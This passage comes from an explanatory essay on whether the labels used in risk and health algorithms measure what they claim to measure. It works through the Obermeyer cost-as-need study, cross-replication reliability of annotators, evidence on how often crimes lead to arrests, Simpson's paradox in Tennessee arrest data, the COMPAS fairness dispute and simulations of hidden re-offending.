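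This test comes last because the consequences of using a label appear only after someone has used it. Jacobs and Wallach describe research on EVAAS, a value-added model widely used in American schools. The model consistently gave lower scores to teachers at schools with more non-white students, poorer students, English learners or students in special education. Some districts used value-added scores to decide whether teachers kept their jobs, which encouraged teachers to teach to the test and weakened the link between test scores and good teaching.

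An unequal result does not prove that a label is wrong. The better teachers might have chosen to work at other schools, although Jacobs and Wallach think social inequality is a far more likely explanation. Deciding between these explanations requires outside evidence about the teachers, such as classroom observations.

### When health costs stood for health need

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared a label already in use with outside evidence. Health systems across the United States were using a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm used total medical cost as its label for need. It predicted each patient's costs for the year from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race.

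The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. A score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolling them.

The algorithm looked fair when measured against its own label, cost, because Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. In the top 5% of scores, for example, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

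Obermeyer and colleagues then replaced cost with evidence about health. If a score reflects need equally well in both groups, this should hold at every score:

average illness of Black patients with that score = average illness of White patients with that score

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. The gap arose because the label was cost. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year, so an accurate prediction of cost understated their illness.

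To find out how much this affected selection, the researchers ran a simulation. They replaced White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained three new models, changing only the label. They tested each on patients it had not been trained on and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

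| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%. The new model was better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones. The share was lower than the simulation's 46.5% partly because a real model has to predict illness, whereas the simulation used patients' actual health during the year.

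An ordinary convergent test could easily have missed the problem, because the three models' predictions were highly correlated and sicker patients generally cost more. The researchers found it when they compared the two groups at the same score.

Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores, 26.9% would have been Black.

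The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The number of recorded conditions is a proxy too. A doctor has to diagnose a condition before it appears in the file, so worse access to care could leave illnesses unrecorded as well as reduce costs. If so, the true gap in health was probably larger than the one the researchers found. The programme was also meant to help the patients who would benefit most, and using either label means assuming that these are the patients with the greatest need.

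With good evidence about re-offending, the same comparison would show that the same re-arrest label corresponds to different rates of re-offending in the two invented groups. Among people with no re-arrest on file, 150 of 850 in group A (18%) have re-offended, compared with 225 of 925 in group B (24%).

### A second pool of annotators

For labels that record human judgements, such as whether a comment is toxic, there may be no laboratory result to check them against. A team can instead ask better-qualified annotators to label a sample of the items again. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, developed the method for comparing two pools that the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog recommends. It starts with a version of kappa that compares only labels from different pools:

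cross-kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement between pools / expected disagreement between pools)

In the blog's example, four people, split into two pools of two, each label the same four items yes or no. Pairing each label from one pool with each label from the other gives four pairs per item, or 16 in total. Four of them disagree, so observed disagreement is 0.25. Expected disagreement comes from pairing every label in one pool with every label in the other, regardless of item. Of those 64 pairs, 28 disagree, so expected disagreement is 0.4375. Cross-kappa is therefore 1 − 0.25/0.4375, or about 0.43.

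Cross-kappa may be low only because the annotators within each pool are inconsistent. The blog's correction for this divides the cross-kappa by the square roots of the pools' reliabilities. The corrected figure estimates how closely the pools' average labels would correlate if each pool were free of random error.

Wong and colleagues tried the method on almost four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, from annotators in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. Four of the results show how differently it can turn out:

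| Emotion and cities | Agreement within each city | Agreement between cities | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness: Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe: Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment: Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Shame: Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.02, 0.44 | 0.21 | 2.31 |

Annotators in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur were inconsistent about awe, but the two cities' average judgements were fairly similar. Contentment is more worrying, because annotators agreed reasonably well within each city but not at all between the two. A team that had hired annotators in only one city would have reported respectable agreement without knowing that the labels depended on the city.

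The corrected correlation for shame exceeds 1, which is impossible, because agreement within Mexico City was so close to zero that the correction divided by a tiny number. When reliability is this low, the corrected figure is useless, and a team should publish the uncorrected figures beside it.

Wong and colleagues describe agreement between pools as a sign of "external validity", meaning that the labels generalise to other annotators. The annotators in the three cities were not authorities on facial expressions, so the comparison cannot show which city's annotators were right about contentment. To check a crowdsourced dataset, Wong and colleagues suggest having trusted experts label a random subset, with at least two labels per item, and comparing the reliability of the two pools. If the crowd workers agree with one another much more than the experts do, the workers may have copied from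 one another, or the instructions may have reduced a difficult judgement to a simple rule.

Correcting for noise does not remove errors that both pools share, such as those the clerks and lawyers can share because they read the same arrest files. The check is much stronger if the second pool also has new evidence, such as video of the arrest or interviews with witnesses.

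## How closely arrests track crimes

The police in the invented example caught 50% of group A's offenders and 25% of group B's. Real arrest probabilities are hard to determine because nobody has a complete list of crimes to compare with the arrests. Researchers estimate them from surveys of victims, surveys that ask people about their own offences, and police files.

### From an offence to an arrest

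An offence has to get through several stages before it appears in an arrest record:

1. Somebody notices it. A shop may put a stolen jacket down to a stock error.
2. The police hear about it. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, describe two routes. A victim or witness may report the offence, or the police may discover it themselves, as with drink-driving and drug possession.
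3. The police record it as a crime. Sometimes they take a report and record nothing.
4. They identify a suspect, which is much easier if the victim knows the offender.
5. They make an arrest. An officer may issue a fine or a warning instead.

The arrest probability is a product of what survives:

arrest probability = share of offences the police hear about × share of those they record × share of those that end in an arrest

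Two groups can differ at any of these stages, and a difference at one stage can add to a difference at another or cancel it.

The main source for the first factor is the National Crime Victimization Survey, in which the US government asks a national sample of households about crimes they suffered in the previous six months and whether the police found out. According to Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, the police heard about 48% of violent victimisations and 30% of property ones in 2024. The share varies a lot by offence. (Aggravated assaults involve a weapon or a serious injury, and simple assaults do not.)

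| Offence | Police heard about it, 2023 | Police heard about it, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rape or sexual assault | 46% | 24% |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% |
| Burglary or trespassing | 43% | 41% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 72% | 75% |
| Other theft | 25% | 25% |

I doubt that the reporting of rape halved in a year while the reporting of robbery nearly doubled. In 2024 the survey tested a new questionnaire on half of its sample, so the figures from the old questionnaire come from half as many households as usual. In *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*, Asher thinks the smaller sample is the most likely reason for the jump in the reporting of serious violence. The changes for rape and robbery pass the usual significance test, but I would not rely on a single year of data for either.

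Pooling several years of data gives more stable estimates. For 2020 to 2023, the Bureau of Justice Statistics estimates that 38% of violent victimisations of people living in cities were reported to police, compared with 43% in suburbs and 51% in rural areas. For rape and sexual assault, the figures were 14% in cities and 52% in rural areas. Their standard errors are about 4 and 7 percentage points, so the gap is real, though its exact size is uncertain.

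The last factor comes from police records. Police "clear" a crime when they arrest and charge someone for it, or when they know who did it but cannot make an arrest for a reason beyond their control, such as the offender's death or a victim's refusal to cooperate. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), police cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes and 17.4% of reported property crimes in 2025. Asher's *Murders in 2025 Were Likely Solved at the Highest Rate This Century* gives a provisional clearance rate of 66.5% for murder.

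A clearance rate overstates the chance of arrest, because some clearances involve no arrest and one arrest can clear several crimes. The FBI estimates that police made 413,991 arrests for 1,119,768 violent crimes in 2025, which is 37 arrests per 100 crimes, ten fewer than the number cleared per 100. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) gives counts of arrests without other clearances, by offence, for 16 states from 2007 to 2016. In those states, police made an arrest in 58% of recorded murders, 50% of assaults of both kinds, 24% of rapes and 24% of robberies.

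Multiplying the share of crimes that police learn about by the clearance rate gives a rough estimate of the share that lead to an arrest. For violent crime other than simple assault, police learned of 51% in 2023 and 60% in 2024, and the clearance rate was 47%, so the estimate is between 24% and 29%. For property crime it is 30% × 17%, or about 5%. These estimates are probably too high, since they ignore reports that the police never recorded and treat every clearance as an arrest. The survey and the FBI also count somewhat different crimes. Still, if arrests miss around three-quarters of serious violence and 95% of property crime, the assumption that re-arrest equals re-offence is far from accurate.

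The picture is better for people who offend often. A re-arrest label needs only one arrest, so if each offence carries the same independent chance p of arrest, then:

chance of at least one arrest in n offences = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each theft independently carries a 5% chance of re-arrest, someone who steals 20 times has a 64% chance of being re-arrested at least once. Assuming independence is optimistic. Fogliato and colleagues cite research on a small group of people who commit more than 100 crimes a year with a low risk of arrest for each one. But even at 1% per crime, 100 crimes give a 63% chance of at least one arrest. Re-arrest is therefore much more likely to identify prolific thieves than people who stole once.

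### What each source can see

Each of the three sources picks up offences at a different stage, so they miss different things.

| Source | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Victim surveys | Crimes the police never heard about, and the victim's description of the offender | Murder, offences with no individual victim, and victims outside the sample |
| Self-report surveys | Drug use, drink-driving and other offences that only the offender may know about | Whatever people hide or forget |
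| Police incident files | The weapon, the injury, the place and whether an arrest followed, for millions of incidents | Everything the police did not discover or record |

The victim survey leaves out some people who may face a high risk of crime. *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* (Lohr, 2025) lists children under 12, people in prisons or nursing homes, homeless people and tourists. Many eligible people also don't take part. In *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026), 53% of eligible households completed the survey, and 78% of eligible people in those households gave an interview.

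The wording of the questions matters too. Because the old and new questionnaires ran side by side in 2024, we can compare how many crimes each one found in the same country in the same year:

| Offence | Old questionnaire | New questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Rape or sexual assault | 561,000 | 911,000 |
| Simple assault | 4.13 million | 5.37 million |
| Aggravated assault | 1.34 million | 1.30 million |
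| Robbery | 642,000 | 626,000 |

Asher (2026) points out in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* that the difference is generally greater for crimes that victims often don't report. So the outside evidence is weakest for the crimes where a check on arrests would be most useful. If the new figure for sexual assault is closer to the truth, every estimate of arrest probability that divided by the old figure was too high.

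Police data also have gaps. In 2025, the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), which collects details of each incident from police agencies for the FBI, covered 89.5% of the population served by enrolled agencies. Its files contain no offender identifiers, so researchers cannot use them to follow one person across crimes. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Methodology and Data Sources* (2025) omits 2021 from its national arrest series because several large police agencies submitted no data that year. It also warns that arrest tables record Hispanic ethnicity separately from race, so analysts cannot compare Hispanic people with Black and White people without counting some people twice.

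*Estimating the Reliability of Crime Data in Geographic Areas* (Brunton-Smith, Cernat and Pina-Sánchez, 2024) compared police-recorded crime with survey estimates in England and Wales. The police data systematically understated crime but were substantially more reliable than the survey. Choosing between the two on reliability alone would therefore mean choosing the measure with the known systematic error.

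### Violent crime in 16 states

Many researchers accept that arrests for minor offences reflect policing, so they prefer to validate risk assessment instruments on arrests for violence, which they regard as a fairer record of what people did. Fogliato and colleagues used the incident files to test this belief. If it is right, a violent offender's chance of arrest shouldn't depend much on race or place.

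The analysis uses incidents from 2007 to 2016 in the 16 states that submitted all their crime data through NIBRS in 2014. To keep the comparison simple, it includes only incidents with one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White. It also excludes incidents that police cleared without an arrest. This leaves about 3.5 million incidents, more than three-quarters of them simple assaults.

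| Offence | Incidents | Arrest followed, White offender | Arrest followed, Black offender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |
| All five | 3,479,346 | 56% | 42% |

For every offence in these files, White offenders were more likely to be arrested than Black offenders, although the gap was small for murder and rape. Taken at face value, these figures imply that arrests for violent crime in these states understate violence by Black offenders relative to violence by White offenders.

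Much of the gap comes from where the incidents happened. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville they made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, the police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. To see how a gap can still appear when the two are combined, suppose that each area had 1,000 assaults and that its arrest rate was exactly the same for both races:

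| | Memphis | Nashville | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black offenders | 890 | 570 | 1,460 |
| Arrests of Black offenders | 231 | 308 | 539 (37%) |
| White offenders | 110 | 430 | 540 |
| Arrests of White offenders | 29 | 232 | 261 (48%) |

An 11-point gap appears even though neither police force treats the two groups differently. Statisticians call this kind of distortion Simpson's paradox. With the real numbers of assaults, the combined gap was 15 points. Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders but only 5% of those with White offenders, so its low arrest rate lowered the state's rate for Black offenders and barely changed the rate for White offenders.

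Detroit had the same effect on Michigan. Police there made an arrest in 20% of simple assaults, compared with 43% in the rest of the state. The city accounted for 36% of the state's incidents with Black offenders and 2% of those with White offenders. South Carolina fits this pattern less well, because its cities and their surroundings had similar arrest rates and the racial gap was large in both. Across states, the share of simple assaults that led to an arrest ranged from under 35% in Arkansas to 82% in Vermont. The average racial gap within a state was 6 percentage points, less than half the overall gap.

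Location does not fully explain the difference, since some of it remained within individual police agencies. The victim's race also seems to matter. Police made an arrest in 62% of aggravated assaults in which both offender and victim were White, compared with 43% when both were Black. The rate for assaults across racial lines was 51% whether the offender was Black or White, so the overall gap for aggravated assault comes from incidents in which the offender and victim were of the same race.

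Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, especially the less serious ones, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Because the files do not directly record effort or cooperation, the researchers cannot decide between these explanations. The share of cases that police closed because the victim would not cooperate did not differ by race, which is slight evidence against the second explanation. Another possibility is that agencies keep their records differently. If a police force files a report only when it makes an arrest, its recorded arrest rate will be misleadingly high.

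### Why the regression gave no stable answer

To compare similar incidents involving offenders of different races, the researchers used a logistic regression to model the odds of arrest for each offence. The model accounted for the age, sex and race of the offender and victim, whether they knew each other, weapons, injuries, the time and place, and the police agency. With the other factors held fixed, a White offender's odds of arrest were about 27% higher for robbery and 3% to 4% higher for assaults. The difference was not statistically significant for rape or murder.

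Those percentages assume that the offender's race changes the odds by the same factor in every kind of incident. If it did, refitting the model on a different mix of incidents would give roughly the same estimate. The researchers refitted the model many times, each time on incidents that were similar in one respect, such as the victim's race or the offender's age. The estimate varied considerably and sometimes changed sign. It was usually positive when the victim was White, but weaker or negative when the victim was Black. For assaults, it was clearly positive in places where the offenders were racially mixed, and close to zero or negative where most were of one race.

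If the effect of an offender's race on arrest depends on the victim's race, a single estimate is an average that depends on the mix of incidents in the data. Suppose that being White raises an offender's chance of arrest by 6 percentage points when the victim is White and lowers it by 2 points when the victim is Black. With equal numbers of Black and White victims, the average effect is +2 points. If 80% of the victims are Black, it is −0.4. Studies of different cities could therefore report opposite effects without any error in the arithmetic. Earlier studies of the same kind of data used similar models and reported one number, which may be partly why they are hard to reconcile.

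Information missing from the files could also be distorting the estimates. Fogliato and colleagues found that arrests were less likely when the offender was Black, and they describe a study by Lantz and Wenger that at first found the same. But when Lantz and Wenger looked only at incidents that a Black person and a White person had committed together, the Black offender was slightly more likely to be arrested. The two offenders share the same victim, street and police force, so this comparison avoids many of the usual objections. Its weakness is that such partnerships may be unusual.

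The dataset has other limits. It records most Hispanic people as White, includes some wrongful arrests that nobody can identify, and omits reports that the police later judged unfounded. Its 16 states may not resemble the other 34. These limits don't justify treating arrests as a neutral sample of violent crime, because a few miscoded records are unlikely to explain differences as large as those between Memphis and Nashville. But they do make the 14-point gap a poor guide to how any particular police force behaves.

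### Offences that police go looking for

For drug and traffic offences, by contrast, Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest. These offences often have no victim to call the police, so the chance of arrest depends heavily on where officers patrol and whom they stop.

Incident files are little help in measuring how closely drug arrests track drug crimes. A reported robbery enters the file whether or not the police catch anyone, but drug possession normally enters it when an officer finds the drugs, with the offender present. An arrest rate for possession calculated from these files could be close to 100% for every group, however unevenly the police searched, because the files leave out the people they never searched.

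Zilka and colleagues used the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which asks people about their own behaviour. They calculated what share of the people who admitted to drug use, drug selling or drink-driving in the past year had been arrested. Among them, Black and Hispanic men were more likely than White men to have been arrested for these offences.

This is better evidence than police records can provide, but it depends on both groups being equally honest. Suppose police arrest 5 of the 100 drug users in each of two groups. If all 100 in the first group admit to using drugs, the survey gives an arrest rate of 5%. If only 50 in the second group admit it, including the five who were arrested, the survey gives 10%, and the difference comes entirely from who was willing to admit drug use. The rate is also per person, so a group whose members use drugs more often would have a higher rate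 even if each use carried the same risk of arrest. I don't think these problems make the finding wrong, since it fits what one would expect from uneven patrols, but they make its size uncertain. Separately, patrols can also affect where later patrols go.

### The case for violent arrests

Criminologists have a serious argument, based on outside evidence, that arrests for violence are fair on average. Hindelang (1978) and Beck and Blumstein (2018) compared the racial make-up of the people police arrested with that of the offenders victims described. Fogliato and colleagues report that the two roughly match, and that Beck and Blumstein concluded that arrests for violence could be an almost racially unbiased proxy for involvement in crime.

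The reasoning is simple. For groups A and B:

B's arrest probability / A's arrest probability = (arrests of B / arrests of A) ÷ (offences by B / offences by A)

If victims attribute 30% of offences to group B and group B makes up 30% of arrests, the ratio is 1. For the two groups of released prisoners, it would be (75/150) ÷ (300/300) = 0.5. This check would therefore have revealed the false gap that the two clerks could not detect. The check also covers crimes that nobody reported, which are missing from police files.

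This seems to clash with the incident files, where police arrested White offenders more often. One way to reconcile them is that two stages partly cancel. Tapp and Coen report that the police heard about 56% of violent victimisations of Black people in 2023 and 42% of those of White people. Most violence in the incident files is between people of the same race, so we can very roughly multiply these by the arrest rates for Black and White offenders:

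Black: 0.56 × 0.42 ≈ 0.23

White: 0.42 × 0.56 ≈ 0.23

The match is partly luck. The 2024 reporting figures give 0.21 and 0.27, and the calculation combines different years, places and definitions of race. But the calculation shows how police could arrest White offenders more often in the cases they know about while arrests overall still resemble what victims describe.

Victims' descriptions of an offender's race are guesses, and in 2024 victims could not give one in 19% of violent incidents. They described the offenders as Black in 28% of the remaining incidents. The share across all incidents would be 23% if none of the unknown offenders were Black and 41% if all of them were. The true share is very unlikely to be at either extreme, but with this much information missing, a comparison with arrests can detect a large bias and may well miss a modest one. Victim surveys also treat Hispanic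 offenders as a separate group, while arrest tables mostly count them as White, so researchers have to adjust one or the other before comparing them.

A more basic objection is that a match between totals doesn't show that each offence has the same chance of leading to an arrest. Suppose groups A and B each commit 100 robberies in the north of a city and 100 in the south:

| | Arrests in the north | Arrests in the south | Total |
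|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| Group B | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 80 of 200 |

The citywide totals match perfectly, but in each half of the city one group is three times as likely as the other to be arrested for the same crime. Anyone who used arrests to compare people in the north would be badly wrong. Fogliato and colleagues make essentially this argument in reply to Beck and Blumstein.

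Officers have less discretion over arrests for serious violence than for cannabis possession, as people who defend using violent-crime arrests to measure crime also point out. This fits the small gaps for murder and rape. But police have to identify a suspect before they can decide whether to make an arrest. Police in Memphis identified so few assault suspects that they could have arrested all of them and still had a low arrest rate.

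The comparison with victim surveys is decent evidence against a large racial bias in national totals for serious violence. It is not evidence that re-arrest is a fair label for comparing people who live in different cities or commit different crimes, and a risk score requires such comparisons.

### Which arrests, and which error

The error also changes over time. The FBI reports that violent crime fell by 9.3% and property crime by 12.4% in 2025. Among agencies that reported arrests for both full years, arrests for violent crime fell by only 2.1% and arrests for property crime by 4.6%. Arrests would therefore have shown only a slight dip in a year when the violent crime rate had its largest fall since the FBI's estimates began in 1936. The murder clearance rate has changed even more. Asher puts it at around 50% in 2021 and 2022, so a murder in 2025 was about a third more likely to be solved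 than in those years. A risk score built on data from the earlier years would reflect a period when a smaller share of murders was solved.

Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, reviewed the extensive research on racial differences in arrest as a measure of crime. They note that most tests for algorithmic bias nevertheless treat arrests as an unbiased measure of offending. It seems settled that this assumption is unsafe, but no single correction will fix it, because the direction and size of the error depend on the offence, the place and the period.

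Mixing offences makes the direction even harder to predict. Suppose two groups, C and D, commit exactly the same offences. Police make an arrest for 50% of C's assaults and 40% of D's, but for 5% of C's drug offences and 10% of D's.

| What each group did | Arrests in C | Arrests in D |
|---|---|---|
| 100 assaults and 100 drug offences | 55 | 50 |
| 100 assaults and 400 drug offences | 70 | 80 |

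Group C looks more criminal in the first row, and D does in the second. The re-arrest label in COMPAS combines offences in the same way. Telling which group such a label favours requires knowing what the arrests were for.

"Arrests are biased" is too vague to check. A claim specific enough to check would be that, between 2007 and 2016, Tennessee police made an arrest in a smaller share of simple assaults by Black offenders than by White offenders, largely because Memphis police made few arrests of anyone. A developer could then decide whether this matters for a tool meant for Memphis, Nashville or both. Neil and Zanger-Tishler found that little research had tried to measure how much errors of this kind distort the tools' scores.

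## Risk scores trained and tested on re-arrest

Developers of risk assessment tools usually use re-arrest records to decide how much weight to give each fact about a person, such as age or past arrests. Researchers usually test the scores against re-arrests too, so any error in the arrest data affects both the tool and the test. Participants in the best-known argument about bias in these tools largely did not address this problem.

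### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, developed by Northpointe (now Equivant), scores people from 1 to 10. Scores up to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, where courts mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters looked for new arrests over the next two years and treated a medium or high score as a prediction of re-arrest.

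| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: share of people without a re-arrest who had a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share of people with a re-arrest who had a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Share of people with a medium or high score who had a re-arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Critics, including Northpointe, pointed to the third row, where a medium or high score means nearly the same thing for both groups. The critics also argued that COMPAS was calibrated, according to *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020). A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score are re-arrested at the same rate, regardless of group.

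No imperfect tool can satisfy both sides when the groups' re-arrest rates differ. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group are re-arrested, and 400 of 1,000 in another. In each group, a tool flags 60% of the people who are re-arrested, and 60% of the people it flags are re-arrested. It therefore flags 500 people in the first group, 200 of whom are not re-arrested, and 400 in the second, 160 of whom are not re-arrested. The false positive rate is 200/500 = 40% in the first group and 160/600 ≈ 27% in the second, although flagged people are equally likely to be re-arrested in both. After several papers proved such results, many people took the gap ProPublica reported to be a by-product of different re-arrest rates.

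Both sides used re-arrest to measure re-offending. ProPublica's reporters left out traffic tickets, arrests for missing a court date and charges for crimes that came before the COMPAS assessment. They also checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that 3.75% had errors in matching people to their criminal records.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a larger mistake: the two-year re-arrest rate in ProPublica's data was 45.1% when it should have been 36.2%. The reporters had dropped people they could not follow for two years, but kept those who had been re-arrested. Correcting this hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, but it affects the third row of the table. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, add that a two-year window includes arrests after a defendant's case has closed, which are not relevant to the risk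 of pretrial release.

All these checks and corrections concern whether the label records arrests correctly. Like the two clerks' agreement, they provide no information about offences that did not lead to an arrest.

### Calibrated for arrest, wrong about crime

In the invented example, 30% of each group re-offend, but the police re-arrest 15% of group A and 7.5% of group B. A tool that gives everyone in group A a score of 15% and everyone in group B a score of 7.5% is perfectly calibrated for re-arrest. But its scores understate everyone's risk of re-offending and wrongly make group A look more dangerous than group B. A judge who detains anyone with a score above 10% will detain all of group A and nobody in group B.

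ProPublica's method would at least show a disparity here, since the false positive rate is 100% in A and zero in B. Northpointe's defence would be that this disparity isn't evidence of bias, because A has twice the re-arrest rate. A's re-arrest rate is in fact twice as high, but the judge wants to know how likely defendants are to commit another crime.

When there are no wrongful arrests, the general relation for people with the same characteristics is:

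re-arrest risk = re-offence risk × arrest probability

Dividing the re-arrest risk by the arrest probability gives the re-offence risk. A re-arrest risk of 15% corresponds to a re-offence risk of 15%/0.50 = 30% in group A and 15%/0.25 = 60% in group B. A score that corresponds to the same re-arrest risk in both groups therefore corresponds to different re-offence risks, unless re-offenders with that score are equally likely to be arrested in both groups. So if police are more likely to catch one group's offenders, evidence that COMPAS is calibrated for re-arrest suggests that it is miscalibrated for re-offending.

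### How little hidden crime it takes

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova calculated how many missing offences it would take to overturn a finding about fairness. They assumed that arrests captured every re-offender among Black defendants but missed some among White defendants. This is unrealistic, but it is a simple way to represent a difference between the groups. The idea that arrests miss more White re-offenders fits the evidence on drug arrests better than the police files on violence from 16 states, where White offenders were more likely to be arrested than Black offenders.

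In the Broward County data, a standard test found no significant racial difference in re-arrest rates at the same COMPAS score. Fogliato and colleagues found that counting as few as 20 people who re-offended but were not re-arrested would make the difference significant, if all 20 were White defendants with a score of 8. ProPublica's table has 966 White defendants with a re-arrest, so 20 more would be an increase of about 2%.

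This is the most damaging arrangement, and nobody would expect every hidden re-offender to have the same score. If hidden re-offenders can make up no more than roughly a tenth of the re-offenders at any one score, the number rises to 30, spread over scores 6, 7 and 8. A different test, which looks for an overall racial gap across all the scores, would fail if hidden re-offenders made up about 7% of White defendants, whatever their scores. In ProPublica's table that would be about 170 people, or one in seven White re-offenders. A failed test means only that a gap is statistically detectable, and the gap could still be small.

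Hidden offences can also make a fair tool look unfair. Fogliato and colleagues built a score from Pennsylvania sentencing records and found that White offenders had fewer re-arrests than Black offenders with the same score, so the score seemed to exaggerate White offenders' risk. Of the 31,607 White offenders, 13,552 were re-arrested. The evidence of unfairness would disappear if another 1,001 (6.9% of all White re-offenders) had re-offended without being re-arrested, provided their scores were distributed in a particular way. A developer who lowered White offenders' scores to match the arrests could therefore introduce a bias.

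The tool's basic accuracy is uncertain too. COMPAS has an AUC of about 0.69 for re-arrest among White defendants, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. If 5% of White defendants were hidden re-offenders, the AUC for re-offending could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. If 12% were, enough to make the two groups' re-offence rates equal, it could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84. The low end applies if the hidden re-offenders have the lowest scores, and the high end if they have the highest.

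We can also use that assumption of equal re-offending to test the claim that ProPublica's gap came from different rates of crime. Most ways of distributing the hidden re-offenders would make the gaps in error rates wider than ProPublica reported. Fogliato and colleagues do not claim that the true rates are equal, or estimate how many offences are missing. But earlier evidence suggests that around three-quarters of serious violence and most property crime lead to no arrest, so a difference of a few percentage points between groups in the share missed is plausible.

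### Simulating the missing crimes

Zilka and colleagues tried to quantify the resulting bias and believe they were the first to do so. They calculated four scores for each of 10,000 people in court records from Harris County, Texas. Two scores came from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely known pretrial tool, one for any new arrest and one for a violent arrest. The others came from a Virginia pretrial tool and OGRS3, a British reconviction scale.

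They first compared Black and White people of the same sex and similar age who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. They then added simulated crimes to everyone's record and matched people on the combined total. The table shows how much higher Black people's scores were on average, as a percentage of each tool's range.

| Score | Matched on arrests | Matched on partly simulated crimes |
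|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| OGRS3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia pretrial tool | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points before the simulation and 4.5 to 11.0 after it. These figures are percentages of the score scale, not differences in the probability of re-arrest. The Virginia scores ran from 0 to 5, for example, so a gap of 10.7% is about half a point on that scale.

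The simulation had four steps:

1. Estimate the arrest rate for each offence by sex, age and race. The rates for drugs and drink-driving came from the self-report survey described earlier, and the others came from the national survey of victims.
2. Divide arrests by the arrest rate to get the total number of crimes. If a group has 100 arrests and an arrest rate of 10%, it committed 1,000 crimes. At a rate of 5%, it committed 2,000.
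3. Decide what share of those crimes to assign to people with an arrest record. The main results assign all of them.
4. Subtract the crimes that led to arrests and distribute the rest at random within each demographic group, giving more to people with more arrests for the same offence.

Most of the result follows from the second step. On average, 20 crimes lead to two arrests at an arrest rate of 10%, but only one at 5%. Matching people on 20 crimes therefore pairs someone who has two arrests with someone who has one. The tools count arrests, so the first person gets a higher score. Once the survey rates differ by race, a gap like this is almost certain to appear, and the simulation adds an estimate of its size.

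That estimate depends on large assumptions, including that national arrest rates hold in one Texas county. The rates for drugs and drink-driving also assume that both groups are equally honest, and they count people instead of offences. The estimate assigns every crime to people with an arrest record, so it leaves out offenders whom the police have never caught.

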